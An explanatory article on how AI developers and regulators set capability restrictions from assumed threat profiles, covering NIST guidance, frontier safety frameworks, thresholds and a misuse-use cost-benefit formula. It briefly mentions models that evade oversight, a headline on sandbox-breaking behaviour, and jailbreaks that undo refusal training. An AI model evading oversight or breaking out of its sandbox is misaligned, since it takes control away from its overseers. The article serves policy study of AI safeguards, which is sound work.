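# Limiting what AI systems can do according to an assumed threat

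## What it means to tie a restriction to a threat

AI developers and some governments limit what AI systems will do because they expect certain people to misuse them. Each limit depends on an assumption about who those people are and how they would cause harm. The assumption usually comes before anyone has attempted the misuse, and it affects what every other user can get from the system.

Claude Fable 5, a language model that the American company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is an example. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 helps users read blood test results, but Anthropic diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, such as how to engineer a virus, to Opus 5, a less capable model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports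 that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks.

Nobody can judge whether a limit on an AI system works without first settling whom it is meant to stop. Anthropic describes a malicious actor developing a biological weapon, and in particular sophisticated people who pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. It also cites US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, surveys the same family of safeguards in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which treats non-state actors as the danger. These actors need different kinds of help. A state programme already employs virologists, while a lone beginner may have nobody to ask. Withholding basic laboratory guidance could hold the beginner back but would barely affect the state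 programme. A limit aimed at the state programme would have to cover advanced work that honest researchers do every day.

A capability restriction is a measure that stops an AI system, or some of its users, from doing a class of tasks. A threat profile is the stated assumption about who will cause harm, what skill, resources and access they will have, how they will cause it, and what they will target. Much of the literature uses the term "threat model" instead, although some writers use that term for an overview of all the dangers. The scope of a restriction is the set of actors, tasks and harms that its makers want it to cover.

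### The parts of a threat profile

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, gives detailed advice on writing a threat profile. It lists four elements: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor could use the model for the task, and how that use would lead to harm. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons gives more detail on what the actor knows, owns and has access to. In total, the advice covers six things that a developer has to state.

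The first element of a threat is the actor. NIST distinguishes states from other actors and gives three examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little funding or expertise. Skill means scientific training and laboratory experience, including the tacit knowledge people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Resources are time, money, materials, premises and suppliers.

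Access here means access to the AI system itself. One person may have only the public chat window, while another may be able to build tools around the model, get past its safeguards, train it further on private data or steal its parameters, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

The route is the chain of tasks that leads from an intention to actual harm, including which of those tasks the model would help with. NIST points out that a model often makes only some of the tasks easier, and that physical infrastructure or distribution may still be obstacles. The target is whoever or whatever is harmed, such as a crowd in a transport hub, animals, crops or an economy.

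Two profiles for the same field of biology can differ on every line. In the table below, the entries for actor, skill and resources follow NIST's categories, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Part | Lone actor with little training | State weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person or a small group with malicious intent | A government pursuing national objectives |
| Skill | Limited expertise | Several expert scientists |
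| Resources | Limited | Extensive, with specialised facilities |
| Access | The public chat window | Stolen parameters, or a model trained further on private data |
| Route | Guidance on obtaining a known agent | Faster design of an enhanced or new agent |
| Target | People in a crowded public place | A rival state's population or economy |

NIST makes the same point about computer security. A criminal organisation and a nation state might both automate the search for software vulnerabilities but use the results differently, so they would need separate profiles.

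The profile also determines how developers should measure danger. Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools available. NIST calls the added danger "marginal risk" and tells developers to compare the model with existing models and other digital tools. It notes that some actors already have a good chance of success by other means, such as a professional laboratory, and the model adds less for them. A model's uplift therefore differs for each combination of actor and task. Anthropic states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but that statement doesn't specify how much a state would gain compared with a beginner.

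Developers must also decide whom a restriction covers, since the threat profile doesn't determine this. A profile may describe a handful of people while the restriction based on it affects everyone, because a developer sees the request but seldom knows who sent it. The decision is hardest for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Virology is the standard example, since the knowledge used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen.

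Developers have two common ways to set the scope of a restriction. A safety classifier sets it by task. This separate AI system detects requests or outputs in a restricted class and blocks or redirects them. Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 includes a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. (NIST uses "margin of safety" differently, for a buffer that covers the gap between the risk a developer measured and the risk a deployed model actually presents.) Trusted access adjusts the scope by actor, giving vetted users abilities withheld from the public.

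NIST wants developers to write their profiles before they train a model, to base them on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and to plan for adding new ones later. It also concedes that people use general-purpose models in ways their developers never considered, which makes a list of profiles hard to complete.

### Ability, willingness and permission

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, treats three ways of restricting an AI system as separate families of measures. Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse inappropriate requests. Access control governs who can use the model and which of its abilities they can reach. An attacker has to get around each one differently. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to get it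 from somewhere else, perhaps from documents supplied with the question. To get past a trained refusal, the attacker needs a request that the model does not recognise as harmful, and to get past an access rule, someone else's credentials.

Anthropic's current models show the difference between ability and permission. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both have the ability to help with virus research, and only the permission differs. Anthropic also limited some of the pair's abilities. Help Net Security reports that during training the company limited gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of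 language models. Performance in those areas was roughly level with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Vetting users cannot give them access to an ability the model never gained.

Regulators have to choose whether to base a restriction on what a model is able to do or on what users can get it to do. NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model is based on ability. It covers, roughly, large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards meant to keep users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities.

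Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this distinction to argue that developers should treat what they call capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. A question that is proper in a classroom may be improper elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that hold in every context, even when someone is actively trying to get round them. For example, they say a model should never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asks and for whatever reason.

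A hard limit is stricter than a capability restriction. If an AI system helps only approved laboratories with part of virology, that is a restriction but not a hard limit, because whether the system helps depends on who is asking.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available measures by where they act:

- On the training data. A developer can filter out material that would teach a dangerous skill, select material for the skills it wants, or generate artificial material for the purpose.
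- On the trained model. Further training can teach the model to refuse, or can try to make it unlearn something it has already picked up.
- On the surrounding system. Classifiers, standing instructions, monitoring and rules about which tools the model may use all work from outside, and leave the model as it was.

The choice of layer affects whether a measure removes an ability or only suppresses it. Siddiqui and colleagues consider system-level measures to be designed to suppress abilities, and they think most refusal training also only suppresses them in practice, since a determined user can often bring the behaviour back. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove abilities, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and re-emerge. A model may also infer missing knowledge from the harmless facts it retains.

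How well a restriction works depends heavily on the access listed in the threat profile. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the user can discard the classifier and everything else around the model, and can weaken its refusals with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider control of the training data the most robust defence for such models. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, an outside classifier is a real obstacle to an actor who has only the chat window, but not to one who has stolen the parameters.

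Even the case for hard limits involves an assumption about the attacker, although the limits themselves don't specify a particular attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues consider the objection that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove cleanly. They grant that removal may fail against an adversary with unlimited resources and full access to the parameters and training data. But they argue that making an ability harder to extract is still worthwhile, because most realistic adversaries have limited resources.

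### Three bases for a limit

A developer or a government could base a restriction on an assumed threat, on what a task requires, or on how capable a system should be overall.

Pharmacies in the United States keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter because some buyers would turn the drug into methamphetamine. The rule's implicit threat profile is a person who makes methamphetamine from shop-bought ingredients. The rule does nothing about smugglers who bring in the chemical in bulk, and it inconveniences people who just have a cold. Limits on AI systems that rest on an assumed threat work in the same way.

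Many developers attach such limits to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed the threshold, for example by becoming able to give substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold still depends on the threat profile, because help that is substantial for a beginner may be trivial for an expert.

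A need-based limit allows only what a task requires, whatever the threat. A hotel key card, for example, opens the guest's own room and perhaps the gym, and the hotel sets this limit without guessing which guests are thieves. Similarly, an AI system that answers questions about a company's deliveries does not need to give advice on toxins, so its operator could leave that advice out without considering who might misuse it.

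Some techniques suit this approach. The Forum discusses distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a more specialised one, and imagines a model that is excellent at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast filtering, which gathers as much data as possible and then removes what is unwanted, with curation, which collects data only for a chosen set of abilities. Curation comes close to a need-based limit, but they add that nobody can list in advance every ability a general model should have.

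A general ceiling limits an AI system's overall capability and is not tied to any one kind of misuse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes one way to set such a ceiling, a threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, and NIST warns that its relationship to capability and to the risk of misuse is uncertain. Anthropic's limit on AI-research skills is not a general ceiling, because it held back a few skills and left related ones, such as coding, unaffected.

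Each of the three bases requires different knowledge. Setting a need-based limit requires understanding the task, and setting a general ceiling requires some measure of overall ability. Setting a limit based on an assumed threat requires knowledge of people who hide what they are doing, some of whom may not have started yet. But such a limit can leave most uses of a powerful general system unrestricted, which is a large part of its appeal to developers who want to sell one. The same restriction can also rest on more than one basis. A developer that blocks virus engineering in a homework tutor might argue that terrorists could misuse it, or that students don't need it for homework. If the terrorists turn out to have other means or other plans, the first argument weakens but the second is unaffected. This raises the question of when an assumed threat is a good enough basis for deciding what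 an AI system may do.

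## How developers turn a threat profile into limits on a model

To turn a threat profile into limits on a model, a developer has to decide which of the model's abilities would matter to the actor in the profile, how much of each ability is too much, and what to do once a model reaches that level. Developers record these decisions in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

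Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, gives the clearest account of the reasoning. Meta starts from a possible catastrophe and works back to a test that its staff can run on a model.

### From a catastrophe to a threshold

Meta begins with outcomes because it expects them to stay the same while models keep changing. An outcome must meet four conditions to enter the framework. There must be a plausible causal path to it, and the harm must be devastating in scale. The harm must also be new, meaning that without general-purpose AI it could not happen at that scale, at that cost, or through that kind of actor. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up slowly fail the last condition, so Meta leaves them to its other safety processes.

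Meta's staff and outside experts then write scenarios that could lead to each outcome. One of the outcomes in chemistry and biology is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In the scenario for that outcome, a small cell of such people gains enough scientific ability to do complex laboratory work. In other scenarios, a well-resourced group of experts scales up production of a high-impact agent, or a group with extensive resources develops a new one faster.

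A scenario shows what limits the actor. The small cell lacks scientific knowledge, while the experts already have it and need help with production or design. In online fraud the limit is labour, because a scam centre needs staff to run fake accounts, talk to victims and launder the money. Sometimes the actor lacks something a model cannot supply. Meta has set no nuclear threshold, partly because the main obstacle for would-be attackers is a lack of materials, much more than a lack of expert information.

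Once Meta has identified the obstacle, it names the abilities that would remove it. For the small cell, these include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. A good tutor needs the same abilities, so Meta cannot forbid them all. It focuses its safeguards on the topics most likely to lead to real harm.

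Meta does not publish the detailed steps in each scenario because it is still working out how to balance openness against security. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Meta has found the right obstacle.

The developer then sets a risk threshold. Meta rates a model "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any one scenario, meaning the model would be a material factor in the outcome. The 2025 version of the framework required the model to "uniquely enable" the scenario. More models meet the new test, but the consequences are milder. Previously, Meta would not release a high-risk model, but now it may do so with sufficient safeguards. Meta would also stop work on a model rated "critical", or dangerous even during development, but now it may continue development with safeguards.

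Measuring whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat requires a numerical cutoff. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and needs no further cyber tests for those outcomes. Allowing ten attempts makes 75% easier to reach, since a model that solves a puzzle in 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

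A model that reaches the threshold gets a provisional "high" rating and then goes through realistic tests. These confirm the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

### Attaching safeguards

Meta matches its safeguards to the access it expects an attacker to have. For a model on its own servers, it assumes the attacker can send requests and will use the best known tricks for getting past refusals. If it plans to release the parameters, it also assumes the attacker can retrain the model.

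Meta then has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Its illustrative standard for biology uses a set of requests whose answers could support weapons development. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. On these percentages alone, a strict threshold could lead to a fairly loose restriction, because a model could pass and still give unsafe answers to more than half of the requests under attack. Meta may demand more from more capable models. If tests without safeguards suggest that a model is "high" risk, Meta also won't release it externally without strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

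### Which actors and harms each developer covers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same procedure but make different choices within it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this second threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

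OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant background create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

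Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its threat actor by resources instead of education. Its main threshold in this field is uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, from April, adds a lower threshold for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

The table shows who and what each framework covers when the danger is deliberate misuse.

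| Developer | Actors in the chemical and biological thresholds | Actors in the cyber thresholds | Limits of the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; expert groups with good resources | None named | Nuclear, radiological and robotic harms are still under study |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | No cyber threshold | No threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for manipulation |
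| OpenAI | Novices with some relevant background; experts | None named | Nuclear and radiological threats are still under study; no threshold for manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None named | Insider misuse is left to ordinary staff controls; the manipulation threshold is exploratory |

All four developers also set thresholds for dangers that need no human attacker, such as a model that evades oversight or speeds up AI research. A threat profile built around a malicious user is of little use in setting these thresholds. Meta defines these dangers by the control that would fail, such as the ability to monitor a model, because it considers many of the eventual harms impossible to foresee.

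A developer can restrict a capability even when its policy sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, yet Fable 5.2 has strong cyber safeguards. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important, and a separate usage policy deals with others. An outsider who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore misjudge what the model refuses to do.

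Developers also do not always commit to every measure they list beside a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend at least its existing level of protection to a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

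The frameworks also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example, and Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI. A fixed starting point keeps each new release from raising the threshold for the next. It also means a model can cross the threshold even if a rival's public model already gives the same help.

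Google DeepMind and Anthropic take rivals into account at a later stage. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an oversight trust if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

### Science graduates and state programmes

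In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy that a model would cross by substantially improving the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has no such threshold for chemical or biological weapons. The nearest equivalent covers well-resourced teams, and Anthropic's example is a programme that has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities.

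Suppose a model can explain standard laboratory methods and diagnose a failed experiment as well as a good doctoral student. It could cross a threshold for helping science graduates without coming close to one for helping state programmes, which already employ people with those skills. A developer worried only about states could release it with few biological safeguards, but one worried about graduates would have to add safeguards before release.

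The choice of actor also affects which safeguards make sense. Very many people hold a science degree, and most of those who might misuse a model would reach it through the ordinary chat window. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it revised its ASL-3 Security Standard, the stricter security it required once a model reached certain capability thresholds. The revised standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The biological threat Anthropic had in mind required large numbers of people to use an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft of the model's parameters.

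A threshold that covers states requires much stronger security, because a state can hire hackers to steal the parameters and then run the model without the classifier. RAND, an American research institute, rates the security of model parameters on a five-level scale. Google DeepMind recommends slightly more than level two for models that cross its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold, because it argues that the actors who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. That argument would fail if the threshold covered states.

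Developers can reasonably concentrate on less skilled actors, because they are numerous, a model can add a great deal to what they know, and a company can realistically stop many of them. But slightly speeding up a capable state programme might do more damage than greatly improving the skills of a beginner who would still fail. A framework that leaves states out of its thresholds may still slow them down, but only where their staff ask for the same things as the actors it covers.

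### Cyber thresholds without an actor

In computer security, the frameworks mostly describe what the model can do, not who would use it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The human attacker's skill hardly matters because the model does the skilled work.

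The threshold had its first real use in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, and took steps such as isolating test environments and monitoring the model's actions so that development could continue.

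OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests led the company to conclude that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened protections, then released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The threshold led to a delay and stronger safeguards, but it did not prevent OpenAI from developing a model with this ability or from releasing it.

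The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold at the time.

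### Risks that the EU names

European rules take some of the choice of harms away from developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
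- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also search for risks that are not on the list. They have to consider possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are serious enough to assess in the same way as the listed ones. The fixed list ensures that no signatory ignores a well-known danger because it is hard to measure. The search is meant to find dangers the list leaves out, since, as NIST concedes, nobody can write down every misuse of a general-purpose model in advance.

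OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the Code. It covers the four risks the Code names and no others. One of the four is manipulation, for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold. The second document sets no levels for manipulation either, because OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which also has to satisfy a California law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack on one hospital network could meet the second definition but not the first.

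Naming a risk such as "cyberattack" leaves most of the threat profile open, including whether the attacker is a teenager, a criminal gang or an army. OpenAI fills in part of the profile by describing the middle of its three cyber levels as substantial uplift to "small organizations", an actor that its Preparedness Framework does not mention. Another signatory could assess the same risk with a different attacker in mind and set different limits.

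### Thresholds based on probability

A developer could also start from the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which define an unacceptable level of risk numerically, such as by the likelihood or severity of an outcome. For cyberattacks, a risk threshold might be a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage.

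Benchmarks and single scenarios can both mislead. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, measures success on those tasks but gives little information about how many people would attempt a real attack or how well the victims are defended. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw that ability out. Yet developers rely on low scores to rule out dangers, as Meta does with its hacking puzzles.

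Single scenarios can also understate the risk when there are many attackers. Suppose that 500 criminal groups each attempt one very damaging attack a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 39%. If a model raises each group's chance to 0.3%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 78%. A test built around a single attack would probably miss the model's effect, because each group's chance of success rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

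Estimating the probability of a harm would also let a developer add up the risk from different routes to it. Meta asks whether a model substantially contributes to any one scenario, so a model that helps slightly with twenty scenarios could stay below the threshold. Using a probability would also mean considering the actor again when setting cyber thresholds, because a developer can't estimate the number of attempts without deciding who might make them.

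The weakness is that nobody has a reliable count of the groups that would attempt such an attack, so a developer that wanted to release a model could choose a figure that supports release. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers capability thresholds currently easier to measure than quantitative risk, but warns that on their own they may miss how people use a system after release.

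Developers have so far used the terms of probability more than its methods. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which combines likelihood with damage, but it gives no figure for either. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks as part of its risk assessment, but its published levels still describe what a model can do. A developer could use rough probabilities to decide where to set a capability threshold, then test models against that threshold. If it published both the threat estimate and the test results, outsiders could dispute the estimate separately.

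## Weighing the benefit of a restriction against its cost

A developer that finds a model has crossed a capability threshold still has to decide whether a restriction's benefit justifies the burden it puts on everyone else. Blocking questions about toxins may stop a poisoner but would also block toxicologists. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sets out a framework for making this judgment, called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents.

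### When limiting a capability makes sense

Anderljung and Hazell start from the view that capability restrictions are usually blunt. Before a misuse does damage, someone has to acquire the ability, carry out the misuse, and reach a victim. Governments and companies can step in at any of these points, or punish the culprit afterwards. To stop AI-written phishing emails, a developer could limit what its model writes, an email provider could filter the messages, or the police could go after the sender. The later measures tend to affect fewer innocent people because whoever takes them knows more. An email filter can check whether the sender's address imitates a colleague's, but the developer sees only a request for a persuasive email, and a marketing department might make the same request.

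"Protecting Society from AI Misuse: When are Restrictions on Capabilities Warranted?" concludes that limiting a capability is warranted when measures at other stages fall short, the potential harm is large, and the capability can be restricted with little effect on legitimate users.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss a drug-discovery model that two researchers altered in 2021 to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Defending the public against a released poison is very hard, and punishment comes too late. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore keep such models on their developers' servers, filter out the most toxic results, and let researchers apply for access to them. They add that controls on making the chemicals probably matter even more. For phishing, by contrast, they think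 better email filters are probably the most effective defence, and that developers should mainly log suspicious requests and investigate repeat offenders.

### The formula

Anderljung and Hazell summarise the tradeoff as a product of four fractions:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

The true positive rate is the share of misuses that the restriction catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses it catches. The effect on misuses is the fraction of a misuse's harm that catching it prevents. The effect on uses is the fraction of a legitimate use's value that is lost when the restriction catches it. If a blocked chemist gets half of what she needed from a weaker model, the effect on uses is 0.5.

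The reason for comparing the product with 1 becomes clear when the terms are regrouped:

- Harm prevented = misuses × true positive rate × effect on misuses × harm per misuse
- Value lost = uses × false positive rate × effect on uses × value per use

The formula divides harm prevented by value lost, so a result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. Anderljung and Hazell call the last two fractions together the "targetedness ratio". Their verbal definition inverts this ratio, putting the loss to legitimate users in the numerator, but in the formula a better-targeted restriction scores higher.

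The formula omits fixed costs, such as building a classifier or reading users' requests, so a result barely above 1 may not be enough. It accounts for measures at other stages through the harm per misuse rather than a separate term. If email filters stop nine phishing messages in ten, each misuse does about a tenth of the harm, and the benefit of restricting the model shrinks in proportion.

Adding up harm and value in this way is a moral choice. A restriction might save a few lives but give millions of people slightly worse answers, and the formula needs a common unit for both. It also doesn't account for how the burden is distributed. Biologists might bear nearly all of the burden of a limit that protects everyone.

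### One classifier, three verdicts

As an invented example, suppose an AI system gets one misuse for every million legitimate uses, and each misuse does ten million times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. A classifier catches 90% of misuses and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate uses. A caught misuser gets no help, and a wrongly flagged user loses half the value of the request. The harm prevented is then 10 × 18 × 2, or 360, times the benefit lost, so the restriction looks like an easy choice.

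Suppose the misusers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that catching one prevents only 1% of the harm. The product then falls to 3.6. If such misusers are also 100 times rarer, it falls to 0.036, and the restriction does far more damage than good. The table shows both sides of each comparison per million legitimate uses, with each use valued at 1.

| Assumed misusers | Harm prevented | Value lost | Product |
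|---|---|---|---|
| No good alternative to the model | 9,000,000 | 25,000 | 360 |
| Nearly the same help available elsewhere | 90,000 | 25,000 | 3.6 |
| Nearly the same help elsewhere, and 100 times rarer | 900 | 25,000 | 0.036 |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, so the verdict changes only because the threat profile does. A developer therefore cannot justify a restriction by publishing its classifier's accuracy alone.

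### What substitutes do to the value of a limit

The fall from 360 to 3.6 comes entirely from the substitutes misusers can find, which differ between actors. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would take to replace a withheld model. A state agency or organised criminal group might steal the parameters, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. Many defenders of computer systems lack these options. Opportunists, who misuse a tool mainly because it is easy to get, hardly look for substitutes.

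With Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. If each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time, as Commey assumes, about 39% of the adversaries would still be without a substitute after a year, compared with about 50% of the defenders and nearly all of the opportunists. A single average for "effect on misuses" hides the fact that the restriction would hold back the most dangerous group least, so a developer should estimate the harm prevented for each actor separately and add up the results.

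Commey also considers a state that already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the model then does not reduce the state's abilities but still deprives defenders of a tool. The restriction can be justified only by the other harm it prevents, such as misuse by opportunists or lasting damage from releasing parameters that nobody can recall.

The balance between these effects depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey compared four release policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release of the parameters, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. Overall, it was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. These results suggest that opportunistic misuse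 is one of the quantities most worth measuring, although the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

A substitute also has to be good at the right task. Commey points out that another model might replace the withheld one for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools and models already available.

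Substitutes can also give a developer a reason to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to do so if a rival releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI introduced it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve companies' policies, objects that such clauses tie safety standards to what the industry does instead of to an absolute level of risk.

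Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and misusers can switch freely between them. If only one company restricts its model, it prevents just 1% of the harm, and the formula gives 3.6 in the example above, or 0.036 if misusers are rarer. If both companies restricted their models and no other substitute existed, the effect would return to 1 and both results would be 100 times higher. Each company could therefore be right that acting alone is pointless, even though together they could prevent the harm. Partly for this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues for minimum thresholds that apply to every developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that many releases, each only slightly riskier than what already exists, can add up to a large increase in risk.

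### Inputs that nobody has measured

A developer can measure how often its classifier is right, at least on test requests, but it is much harder to find out how many people would misuse the system and how much harm they would do. Anderljung and Hazell called for empirical estimates of the tradeoff.

Anterola and colleagues attempt part of this work by estimating the harm AI adds through each kind of misuse. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Many of the other inputs, including success rates, are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons,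 they consider the evidence too limited to support any number.

More detailed models have not removed the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI increased the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios. Neither beginners nor experts consistently gained more from AI, so a developer cannot assume that a restriction aimed at beginners covers most of the added risk. The study advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

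This is difficult partly because no single organisation has all the information. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors. A company that fills in the formula alone has to guess at the threat.

Righetti (2025) gives an example of an honest guess in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The threat profile is narrow, covering only an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, how many of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

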